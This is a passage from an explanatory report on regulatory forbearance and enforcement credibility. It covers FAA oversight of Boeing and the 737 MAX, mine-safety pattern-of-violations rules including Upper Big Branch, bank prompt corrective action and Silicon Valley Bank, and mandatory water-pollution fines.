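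Inspections became more thorough, and inspectors began to witness tests of blowout preventers, which could keep them on a rig for several days. By March 2012 the Gulf region had a net gain of 19 inspectors, though training new ones could take up to two years. In the first nine months of 2011, inspectors found violations in more than 19% of rig inspections, roughly double the highest rate of the previous decade. Rigs are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in a year when the whole industry was under scrutiny, so the inspectors had probably become stricter or more skilled.

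Penalties changed less. GAO found that by the end of September 2011, about 2% of that year's rig violations and 3% of its platform violations had led to a fine, though some cases were probably still open. The maximum fine rose only to $40,000 a day, and officials said changing the structure of the fines would require new legislation or rules. Records still lacked correction dates for about half of the violations recorded since 2000, so the government could not tell promptly whether operators had fixed them.

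In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the two bureaus, putting offshore leasing and safety enforcement back in a single agency. Democrats and environmentalists objected that this reversed a key reform made after the spill, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

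## The FAA and Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the new model kept pushing the nose down because a sensor wrongly showed it was too high.

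The FAA knew far more about Boeing's failings than MMS knew about the Deepwater Horizon's. It had recorded repeated violations in Boeing's factories and engineering offices, and in December 2015 Boeing signed a settlement that exposed it to further fines if it did not improve. Boeing missed some of its targets, but the FAA penalized it for this only after the agreement had expired. This is a fairly clear case of forbearance, though its connection with the crashes is much less certain because Boeing also hid important facts about the software.

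### Boeing employees who check for the FAA

The FAA must approve an airliner's design, and each aircraft built to it needs an airworthiness certificate. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees do much of this work. They know the aircraft well, and delegating to them frees FAA engineers for the parts that most need outside scrutiny. But Boeing pays them, and an employee who refuses to approve something may delay a delivery that colleagues are counting on.

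Laris (2019) reported in *Boeing has a long history of failing to fix safety problems* that some senior members of the unit sometimes openly took Boeing's side in disputes over safety standards, and even travelled to Washington to make its case. Other members felt pressure from Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

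The FAA responded slowly to this pressure. It took a formal compliance action against Boeing in November 2018, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. It proposed fines in August 2020. The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million* reports that the agency accused at least four managers of pressuring safety engineers who worked on the 787. The engineers seem to have resisted. Aviation Week's *FAA Blasts Boeing's Commercial Operation For Ongoing Noncompliance* reports that the FAA concluded they had made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them.

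Delegation can also leave the FAA knowing less about a design. The Seattle Times reported that FAA managers pushed their engineers to hand more of the safety assessments to Boeing as the company hurried to certify the MAX in 2015. The series is reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*.

### The FAA's compliance policy

In June 2015 the FAA announced a new approach to all violations. If a firm was willing and able to comply, inspectors would normally use a compliance action, such as counselling, training or a change of procedure. The FAA reserved fines and licence suspensions for reckless or intentional conduct, unacceptable risks and firms that failed to complete a correction.

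The office that oversees aircraft manufacturers closed 280 enforcement actions in 2012 and 28 in 2019, including warning letters as well as fines, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020). Across the FAA, warning letters and similar notices fell from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000, while fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly. The agency was therefore mostly replacing one mild response with another.

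The FAA argued that accidents had become so rare that it needed to find hazards before anyone was hurt, and that it relied on companies for the data. The same reasoning supports confidential reporting by pilots, but here it was applied to firms that can save money by breaking the rules. Officials in six of seven field offices told GAO that the policy made it easier to get a firm's cooperation, and AIN (2020) reported examples of firms that no longer felt a need to hide things. But nobody at the FAA was in charge of the policy as a whole, and the agency had never evaluated whether the policy improved safety.

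GAO also noted that the FAA generally has to propose a fine within two years of a violation, so an inspector who gives a firm too long to correct a problem can lose the power to punish the firm.

### The 2015 settlement

Boeing's settlement, signed six months after the new policy, closed 13 enforcement cases with case numbers from 2010 to 2015. According to FlightGlobal, the cases involved violations in production, delegation and certification. The FAA classed most of them as apparent failures of corrective action, meaning Boeing had promised a fix and then either not made it or let the problem return. In one example from Laris, Boeing's workers kept leaving out lock wires, which stop bolts from working loose in flight. Boeing was also more than 300 days late in giving airlines the information they needed to make fuel tanks less flammable, under a rule that followed a fatal explosion in 1996.

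Boeing paid $12 million and accepted obligations in 12 areas for five years, such as finding the root causes of violations and submitting safety documents on time. It also accepted a deferred penalty, a fine agreed in a settlement but payable only if the firm later fails to keep its promises. The most it could owe was another $24 million. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) laid down a yearly procedure:

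1. Boeing reported on its performance by 15 January, starting in 2017.
2. The FAA had eight weeks to tell Boeing whether it was satisfied, and had to give written reasons if it was not.
3. Boeing had 20 working days to reply, and could propose a plan to cure the deficiency.
4. If the FAA rejected the plan, or Boeing failed to carry it out, the FAA could charge part of the $24 million, in proportion to the shortfall.

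The FAA could charge at most $12 million for failures up to June 2018 and at most another $12 million for later ones. Boeing gave up any right to appeal, so the FAA did not have to fear a long court fight. This made the threat easier to carry out, but the agreement left the decision to the FAA's discretion, so it only partly solved the commitment problem.

Some of the leniency was explicit. Factory workers stamp records to certify that they have done a job, and some had stamped falsely. The FAA agreed that for the first two and a half years it would not fine Boeing for certain false stamps by individual employees, to give the company time to find out why they happened. The concession did not apply if a superior had pressured the worker, or if Boeing had not properly applied an approved correction.

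### When the FAA knew Boeing was missing its targets

The FAA knew by 2018 that it might have grounds to charge Boeing under their agreement. Laris reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations, and that in 2018 the FAA had chosen not to invoke provisions worth up to $12 million, the full amount available for the first half of the agreement. The FAA told Laris that it raised its concerns with Boeing for resolution, as the agreement provided. Boeing said that it had invested heavily in improvements and that this was how the system was supposed to work.

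In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had still not resolved all the problems, including its weakness at finding root causes. On 25 February 2021, seven weeks after the agreement expired, the FAA (2021) announced that it was charging Boeing $5.4 million for failing in five of the 12 areas. In a letter that The Day quoted, an FAA lawyer wrote that Boeing's performance had in some cases "regressed, despite planned and implemented corrective actions and cure plans". Under the agreement, Boeing would propose a cure plan only after the FAA had notified it of a deficiency in writing, so the FAA had evidently identified at least some of the failures well before it charged for them.

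The $5.4 million charge was less than a quarter of the maximum. If all 12 areas had counted equally and Boeing had failed completely in five, a proportionate charge would have been $10 million. But Boeing may well have partly met its obligations in those five areas, so $5.4 million isn't obviously too low. An FAA official told Laris that Boeing deserved credit for what it had done. The company had improved some confusing instructions for mechanics and audited a sample of its suppliers.

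The delay is harder to defend. The FAA could have charged part of the penalty in 2018, when Boeing still had two years left to improve, and kept the rest in reserve. A charge made after the agreement ended could not affect how Boeing carried it out. Even the full $24 million would have been small for a company that earned over $20 billion in profit between the signing and September 2018, but a prompt charge would at least have shown Boeing that the FAA would penalize missed targets.

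### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The software involved in the crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. If a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far, based on a single sensor's reading.

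The inspector general concluded that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the wider range (Insurance Journal, 2020), but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The panel thought that staff who fully understood the system would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

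Boeing deliberately made MCAS harder to understand. House investigators found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because they feared that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A member of Boeing's ODA unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that helps decide how much training pilots need. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

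In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning light did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. The light was meant to come on when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. It was not essential for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing broke the rules by delivering aircraft without a working one. According to DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the two Democrats who had led the House investigation, Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix the light, kept building aircraft with the fault, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

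The best-documented cases of FAA managers overruling their own engineers involved dangers other than MCAS. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) reported in its preliminary findings that managers had sided with Boeing in disputes about lightning protection on the 787 and about the risk that fragments from a failing engine could damage the MAX's rudder cables. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee that engineers with relevant expertise went unheard during the certification of both aircraft. Decisions like these may have taught Boeing that it could appeal to managers when an engineer objected. They don't show that any manager knew MCAS was dangerous and approved it anyway.

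### Did forbearance contribute to the crashes?

Before the Lion Air crash, the main problems with MCAS were concealment by Boeing and poor communication inside the FAA, not forbearance.

The timing also makes the uncollected penalty an unlikely cause. Boeing met to discuss how to describe MCAS in 2013 and extended the software's range in 2016. The FAA's first yearly review under the settlement was not due until March 2017, the month it certified the MAX, so nothing Boeing learned from those reviews could have influenced the design. The earlier enforcement cases might have influenced it, since Boeing had spent years making promises to the FAA and breaking them, and at least one case had been open since 2010. But no document shows that anyone working on MCAS had those cases in mind. Managers also had a strong commercial reason to play the system down, because airlines wanted an aircraft that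 their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training.

Boeing's 2017 decision to keep quiet about the warning light fits better. Boeing had good reason then to think that admitting a violation would bring a request for a plan rather than a large fine. But a company that expects mild treatment also has less reason to hide a violation, so Boeing may equally have kept quiet because it feared the FAA's reaction.

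After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about the danger. It ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the software misfired. The House committee found that the FAA's own analysis in December 2018 estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials apparently believed that alert pilots could manage the risk. Letting the plane fly was the FAA's most serious failure to use a power it had, although it was more a misjudgement about safety than a decision to excuse a violation. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

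The clearest forbearance related to the MAX came later. When members of Congress asked what the FAA had done about the 2013 plan, its administrator, Steve Dickson, replied in January 2022 that the agency had not investigated or acted against individuals at Boeing. He pointed to the Justice Department's investigation and two outside reviews. DeFazio and Larsen answered that neither review had examined the 2013 minutes. Dickson also wrote that the FAA had taken no action against the ODA staff involved with the faulty warning light, because they had followed an approved process. If that is correct, an approved process allowed Boeing to keep delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design.

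### Fines and the criminal case after the crashes

The FAA imposed several penalties on Boeing in 2021, none of them for the design of MCAS. In February Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million over the pressure on ODA staff. The FAA dropped an allegation that managers had retaliated against someone who reported the pressure, after reviewing the evidence further. In May Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million for installing unapproved sensors on 759 aircraft and submitting about 178 for certification with potentially faulty wing parts, according to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021). This settlement again included a deferred penalty of up to $10 million. Fox Business' *Boeing to pay at least $17M to settle enforcement cases on 737* noted that federal law capped the amounts.

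The Justice Department could demand far more than the FAA. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms of a settlement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $244 million fine. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families.

This arrangement was much like the FAA's deferred penalty, and prosecutors had similar difficulty enforcing it. In May 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July (WBUR, 2024), but a judge rejected the plea deal in December, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor. In 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement with Boeing, worth about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and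 asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Justice Department gave Boeing credit for continuing to improve its compliance programme after the breach. The judge doubted that the new agreement held Boeing to account, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025, so Boeing avoided the conviction that prosecutors had originally threatened.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had removed the plug to give access for a repair, then put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

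The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in June 2025 that the main cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers properly. It named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing factor. Boeing had documented problems with its procedure for removing parts for at least ten years, and the FAA had neither recognised the pattern nor made sure that Boeing dealt with it.

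These violations are stronger evidence about forbearance than anything in the history of MCAS, because they involved the same procedure that failed on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The evidence is still mixed, because the FAA missed the pattern, a failure like the one FSIS described at Jarratt. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) similarly judged those processes ineffective.

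In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for hundreds of violations at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems between September 2023 and February 2024. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so the company could deliver it on schedule. Boeing had settled much the same accusation in 2021. In that settlement, the FAA reserved the right to count the violations as prior history that could justify a harsher sanction later, possibly even suspending a certificate. The agency said $3.1 million was the most the law allowed it to seek.

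### The production cap

By then the FAA was already using a much stronger measure. In January 2024 it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The FAA has since allowed nine more a month. At a rough guess of $50 million per aircraft after discounts, that increase is worth about $5.4 billion a year in revenue, a thousand times the deferred penalty that Boeing paid in 2021. A cap delays much of the revenue rather than eliminating it, because airlines mostly keep their orders, but a delay on that scale is still expensive.

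The cap was also easier to use than the FAA's most severe powers. Stopping production would have hurt airlines, suppliers and tens of thousands of workers, so Boeing could reasonably doubt that the FAA would do it. The cap limited only growth, so it spared existing jobs, and the FAA could relax it gradually as quality improved. This gave the FAA the middle step that many enforcement pyramids lack. Unlike a fine, the cap also kept costing Boeing money until the company improved.

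Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that the FAA had gradually raised the production cap to 47 a month by the summer of 2026. It's hard to tell how much of Boeing's improvement came from the cap. For most of 2024, quality problems and then a strike kept production below 38 a month, so at first the cap mattered mainly because it threatened the company's recovery plans. Boeing also had other reasons to improve, including new leaders, anxious customers and a criminal case. The cap probably helped, since it made the growth Boeing most wanted depend on the FAA's judgement of its factories.

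The production cap is weak evidence of the FAA's enforcement credibility because the agency imposed it only after a panel had come off an aircraft carrying passengers. Boeing could conclude that the FAA will restrict production after a frightening accident, but it has less reason to expect the same response when audits repeatedly find the same missing paperwork.

### The return of Boeing's powers

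The FAA had also taken back some of the work it had delegated. It began issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found that the two groups reported similar results, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for both models. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes the decision as the outcome of an eight-month safety review.

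Alternating weeks was a sensible test, like the alternating state and federal examinations of US banks. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results, and they may be less careful now that it has stopped. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said government inspectors would continue to oversee the factories and could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. Boeing said it would keep working under the FAA's oversight to build safe aircraft.

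An expert panel on delegated oversight made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

The FAA has continued to approve Boeing's plans since then. In October 2026 it certified the largest version of the MAX, and the approval triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In November Boeing cleared another regulatory hurdle for an additional 737 assembly line, but it must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

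## Rules that oblige a regulator to act, in mines and banks

In 2018 the FAA was allowed, but not required, to charge Boeing part of its deferred penalty. Some laws remove that choice by requiring a regulator to act once certain facts appear in its records. In principle this solves the commitment problem, because officials must carry out a threat even if they would rather not. Congress has tried this approach with dangerous mines and weak banks, and New Jersey and California with water pollution.

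### The pattern-of-violations power

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects mines and cites violations. It labels a violation "significant and substantial" if it is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. Under the Mine Act of 1977, MSHA must send a formal notice to an operator with a pattern of such violations. If inspectors find another one within 90 days, they must order miners out of the affected area until the operator corrects the violation. Each further significant and substantial violation brings another order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. For a busy coal mine, repeated stoppages can cost far more than fines.

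Everything after the notice is compulsory, but Congress left the Labor Department to define a pattern of violations. The department took nearly 13 years to write a rule, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). The 1990 rule added two limits not in the Act. MSHA would count only final citations, those no longer open to appeal, and it would warn an operator before issuing a notice. MSHA argued that such a severe sanction required clear notice. Some commenters on the rule predicted that operators would contest every serious citation to keep it from counting.

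For the next 17 years, MSHA's district offices screened mines by their own reading of the rule and issued no notices. After three fatal accidents in 2006, headquarters wrote a computer program to do the screening and ran it five times between 2007 and 2009.

| Stage | Number of mines |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 89 |
| Sent a warning letter | 68 |
| Recommended for a notice by district managers | 9 |
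| Given a notice | 1 |
| Subjected to the compulsory orders | 0 |

Ten of the flagged mines got no letter because managers, who thought MSHA lacked the staff to monitor more mines, had capped the number of letters. In one round, the cap was one mine per field office and three per district. A mine that did get a letter could avoid a notice by cutting its rate of serious citations by 30%, or to the national average. Submitting a written plan gave it another 30 days. The plans ranged from a one-page memo to more than 80 pages, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried them out.

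Three of the last nine mines escaped because the department's own lawyers reviewed the citations and had some changed. Another three escaped because the independent commission that hears operators' appeals altered the citations, in one case after MSHA had issued the notice. A senior official spared two more because of steps such as employee training, and the new owner of the ninth got more time.

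### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009, including 48 orders to withdraw miners from part of the mine. Massey challenged most of the serious citations, and such cases could take years to resolve, according to a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette report quoted by ProPublica. Contested citations did not count towards a pattern of violations until they were resolved, so Massey could delay a pattern notice by appealing.

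Even so, the mine had enough final citations to qualify for a warning in the 2009 screening. A programming error left out eight citations that Massey had neither contested nor paid, so the screening missed the mine. The Department of Labor (2010) acknowledged that the mine would very likely have received a warning letter without the error.

MSHA's director said the error had no bearing on the explosion because the mine had made improvements even without a warning, according to Insurance Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010). If so, the test for improvement was poor, since a mine could pass it and still have an explosion the following spring.

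MSHA left other powers unused. Its district office failed to send headquarters eight violations that met the criteria for review as "flagrant", a category which carries much higher fines. Because it was short of staff, the office also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

Operators must spread powdered limestone in a coal mine so that the coal dust cannot carry an explosion. An inspector collected dust samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March, but the laboratory did not finish its standard tests until 7 April, two days after the disaster. MSHA then cited the mine for a significant violation. In 2011 it concluded that flagrant safety violations had contributed to a coal dust explosion, as Courthouse News reported.

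This is a stronger case than the Deepwater Horizon, because the mine itself had a long record of serious findings. But MSHA had stopped work in parts of the mine 48 times in a year, so it had hardly taught Massey that findings carry no consequences. Massey more likely learned that each stoppage would be short and that appeals could delay the fines and the pattern notice. Massey also hid violations by warning crews underground when inspectors arrived, which would have undermined any rule that relied on what inspectors found.

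### The 2013 rule

In April 2011, MSHA put two mines on pattern status, the first in the Act's history. It did so under the old rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why MSHA had put no mines on that status in the previous three decades. The inspector general had also blamed a lack of leadership under several administrations.

A 2013 rule removed the warning letter and let MSHA count citations still under appeal. Operators therefore gain less by contesting every citation, but MSHA may now stop work at a mine because of citations that a judge later throws out.

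MSHA later reported fewer mines with chronic violations. It is hard to credit the rule with much of the decline, because coal production was falling and inspectors had paid closer attention to the worst mines since 2010. Mines selected when their records are at their worst also tend to improve without intervention. Of the ten mines that avoided a warning because of the caps, eight later reduced their rate of serious citations without one.

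### The savings and loan crisis

After forbearance proved costly in banking, Congress wrote into law the conditions under which regulators must act. Savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent. Their regulator let them stay open, in effect betting that waiting for a recovery would cost less than closing them at once.

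An invented example shows why the bet was bad. A thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million, so closing it today would cost the insurance fund $5 million and leave the owners with nothing. Suppose the owners put the money into property loans that have an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The owners keep $5 million if the loans pay off, and the fund owes $25 million if they fail. On average, the loans lose $5 million, but the owners gain $2.5 million and the fund's expected cost rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

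Interest rates did fall, but most of the troubled thrifts never recovered. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that the delay had roughly doubled the cost of the crisis, adding about $66 billion. That estimate depends on assumptions about what early closure would have cost. Thrifts and banks together cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996).

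### Prompt corrective action

GAO's *Bank Supervision* examined 72 cases in which regulators had dealt with banks short of capital, and judged that the regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, though regulators may have used those powers where they expected them to work. GAO recommended a "tripwire" system that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

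In 1991 Congress adopted a rule of this kind for banks, called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires regulators to take harsher steps as that capital shrinks. The law uses several ratios, the simplest being capital as a share of assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main compulsory steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
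| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | At least one tougher measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Seizure within 90 days, unless regulators agree that another course is better |

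The last step, closing a bank while it still has some capital, matters most. In theory, this should cost the insurance fund nothing, and the owners can no longer gamble with other people's money.

The system faced few bank failures until the financial crisis. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2011, costing the fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). From 2008 on, every bank that went through prompt corrective action and failed caused a loss. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through it.

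GAO's main explanation was that capital falls only after a bank is already in trouble. When a borrower stops paying, the bank can take months to record the loss, and its capital doesn't fall until it does. Problems with loans, earnings or management usually appear first. By the time capital falls below the 4% line, it may be too late to save the bank. Its assets may also be worth less than its accounts suggest, so a bank that reports 2% capital may actually owe more than it owns.

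More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulators' watch list, on average for more than a year beforehand. The law left regulators free to act before capital fell, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the final days before the failure. A compulsory step at 4% may make waiting easier to justify, since an official can point to the law's timetable, though GAO did not test this.

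The comparison of losses is imperfect because banks that fail without passing through the categories may differ from those that decline slowly. It also cannot show how many banks raised capital to stay out of the lower categories, which regulators described as one of the system's benefits. The inspectors general of the banking agencies were less critical, concluding that regulators had applied the rules properly and that the reliance on capital and the suddenness of the slump had limited the results (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). GAO surveyed 29 experts, and 23 wanted to modify the system. GAO asked regulators to consider additional triggers that did not depend on capital, and the regulators generally agreed.

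### Silicon Valley Bank

They had not added such a trigger when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, and the capital triggers were not met. SVB's capital was about 8% of its assets at the end of 2022, well within the top category.

The reason is the way banks value bonds. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% interest, and market rates then rise to 4.5%. A buyer would now pay only about $76. If the bank says it will hold the bond until it matures, its accounts still show $100. SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, and its unrealised losses grew larger than its capital, which would have put it in the bottom category if those securities had been valued at market prices.

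On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March, so a rule giving them 90 days to act would have been too slow to help.

A trigger based on market prices would have fired much earlier, but also at many other banks. US banks had about $620 billion in unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022, and most of those banks survived. SVB was unusual because 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit and came largely from technology companies backed by the same kind of investor. A good trigger would have had to account for both the losses and the risk of a run.

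Supervisors could have acted without a trigger. The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to the company from 2019 on, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. Of those 31, 12 required immediate attention, and six had been open since November 2021 and concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand.

Supervisors were slow to escalate, and at least once they abandoned a planned action. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, about its computer systems, but then dropped the matter because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it. Supervisors began another enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later, according to the ABA Banking Journal's report on GAO's findings.

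According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general was more critical of the staff than the Fed's own review was, and did not blame the cultural shift under Quarles. The consultancy Starling reported the first findings of a further review in September 2026. It concluded that staff knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). Starling attributed the delay to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion about who could decide.

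According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, Starling's first findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews. They therefore add little new evidence so far. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also alleged that Starling had a significant conflict of interest. Still, what staff told the Fed in 2023 is consistent with a fear of acting on a doubtful case, whoever was responsible for that fear.

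### Bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 two US regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, narrowed their instructions to examiners, telling them to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026) in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Their rule sets a higher standard for both supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. The agencies said that examiners had paid too much attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

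In November 2025, the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed with a deficiency in one of three areas: capital, liquidity or governance. Previously it needed satisfactory marks in all three. About 80% of large banks were rated well managed by June 2026, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). At least part of that rise probably comes from the new definition. Up to 188 more community banks may also qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year, under a law Congress passed in 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

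Supporters can point to SVB itself. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had drifted towards something like management consulting and needed to return to core financial risks. The open findings partly support this, since roughly 13 of the 31 dealt with computer systems and data security, and only seven with liquidity or interest rates.

Fewer findings could also make each one more credible. A bank with 31 open findings and no penalty has little idea which ones matter. It might take five findings seriously if ignoring any of them led to a penalty. But the OCC and FDIC have also made penalties harder to impose, so a bank that ignores a finding may be no more likely to be penalized. A higher standard also seems poorly suited to examiners who were already afraid to act without certainty.

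In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits on bank examiners. She warned that the limits could obstruct oversight of new risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The Fed has begun sending senior officials a monthly report of unresolved supervisory concerns. The report makes it harder for a finding to go unnoticed for 16 months, as SVB's liquidity findings did, but it doesn't require anyone to impose a sanction.

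### Minimum fines for water pollution

New Jersey adopted a simpler design in 1990, as did California in 1999. A factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit with numerical limits, and it must test its own discharge and report the results. In both states, exceeding a limit by 40%, or by 20% for more toxic pollutants, generally counts as a serious violation and carries a compulsory fine. The minimum fine per violation is $3,000 in California and $1,000 in New Jersey, where it rises to $5,000 for repeat offenders. California also fines smaller violations once a plant has had more than three in six months.

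This design leaves officials much less to decide than the mine rule did. Nobody has to judge whether violations form a pattern, because the plant's own report contains the number. The fines are small and can hardly deter a plant that would have to spend millions on new equipment, but they ensure that every serious violation costs the plant something, provided the agency collects. California's regional boards fell behind on issuing the fines even though they were mandatory, and in 2008 the state launched a drive to clear the backlog.

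The fines could also be harsh in trivial cases. California treated every 30 days of delay in filing a monitoring report as a serious violation, so a small plant could owe $18,000 for a report six months late, even if it had discharged nothing. The legislature later softened the rule for plants with no discharge. Automatic sanctions are safer when they are small, because a compulsory shutdown on grounds as minor as a late report could deprive a town of its main employer.

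### How people avoid the trigger

A compulsory sanction also changes how people treat the finding that triggers it. A firm has more reason to fight a citation that could close its mine than one that leads to a modest fine. Officials who think the sanction excessive may soften the finding to avoid imposing it. When nine mines came close to a pattern notice, the department's lawyers examined every serious citation, and some lost the "significant" label. The lawyers may have been right about each one, but they examined the citations so closely only because the label could lead to a pattern notice.

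An inspector can do the same thing earlier and leave no trace, by giving a verbal warning or recording a serious fault as minor. A bank examiner can accept an optimistic value for a doubtful loan, which keeps the bank's capital above the level that triggers action. The problem is worst where the trigger is an inspector's opinion and smaller where it is a measurement. However, a plant that tests its own water could falsify the result, so self-reporting requires heavy penalties for lying.

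Forcing regulators to act also removes discretion that may be valuable, since inspectors often know which violations are dangerous. One compromise is to let officials hold back but make them give reasons. Under the last step of prompt corrective action, regulators who want to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open for more than 90 days must already agree on an alternative and document why it is better. Congress could have applied the same rule to SVB's liquidity findings by requiring the Fed either to begin enforcement within, say, a year or to record why it had not. That deadline would have fallen in November 2022, four months before the run.

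## What studies of many firms show about penalties

Upper Big Branch, Silicon Valley Bank and the Deepwater Horizon became case studies because each ended in disaster. As with the Boar's Head plant, these case studies leave out firms that had similar records but no disaster, so they can't show whether unpunished findings make disasters more likely.

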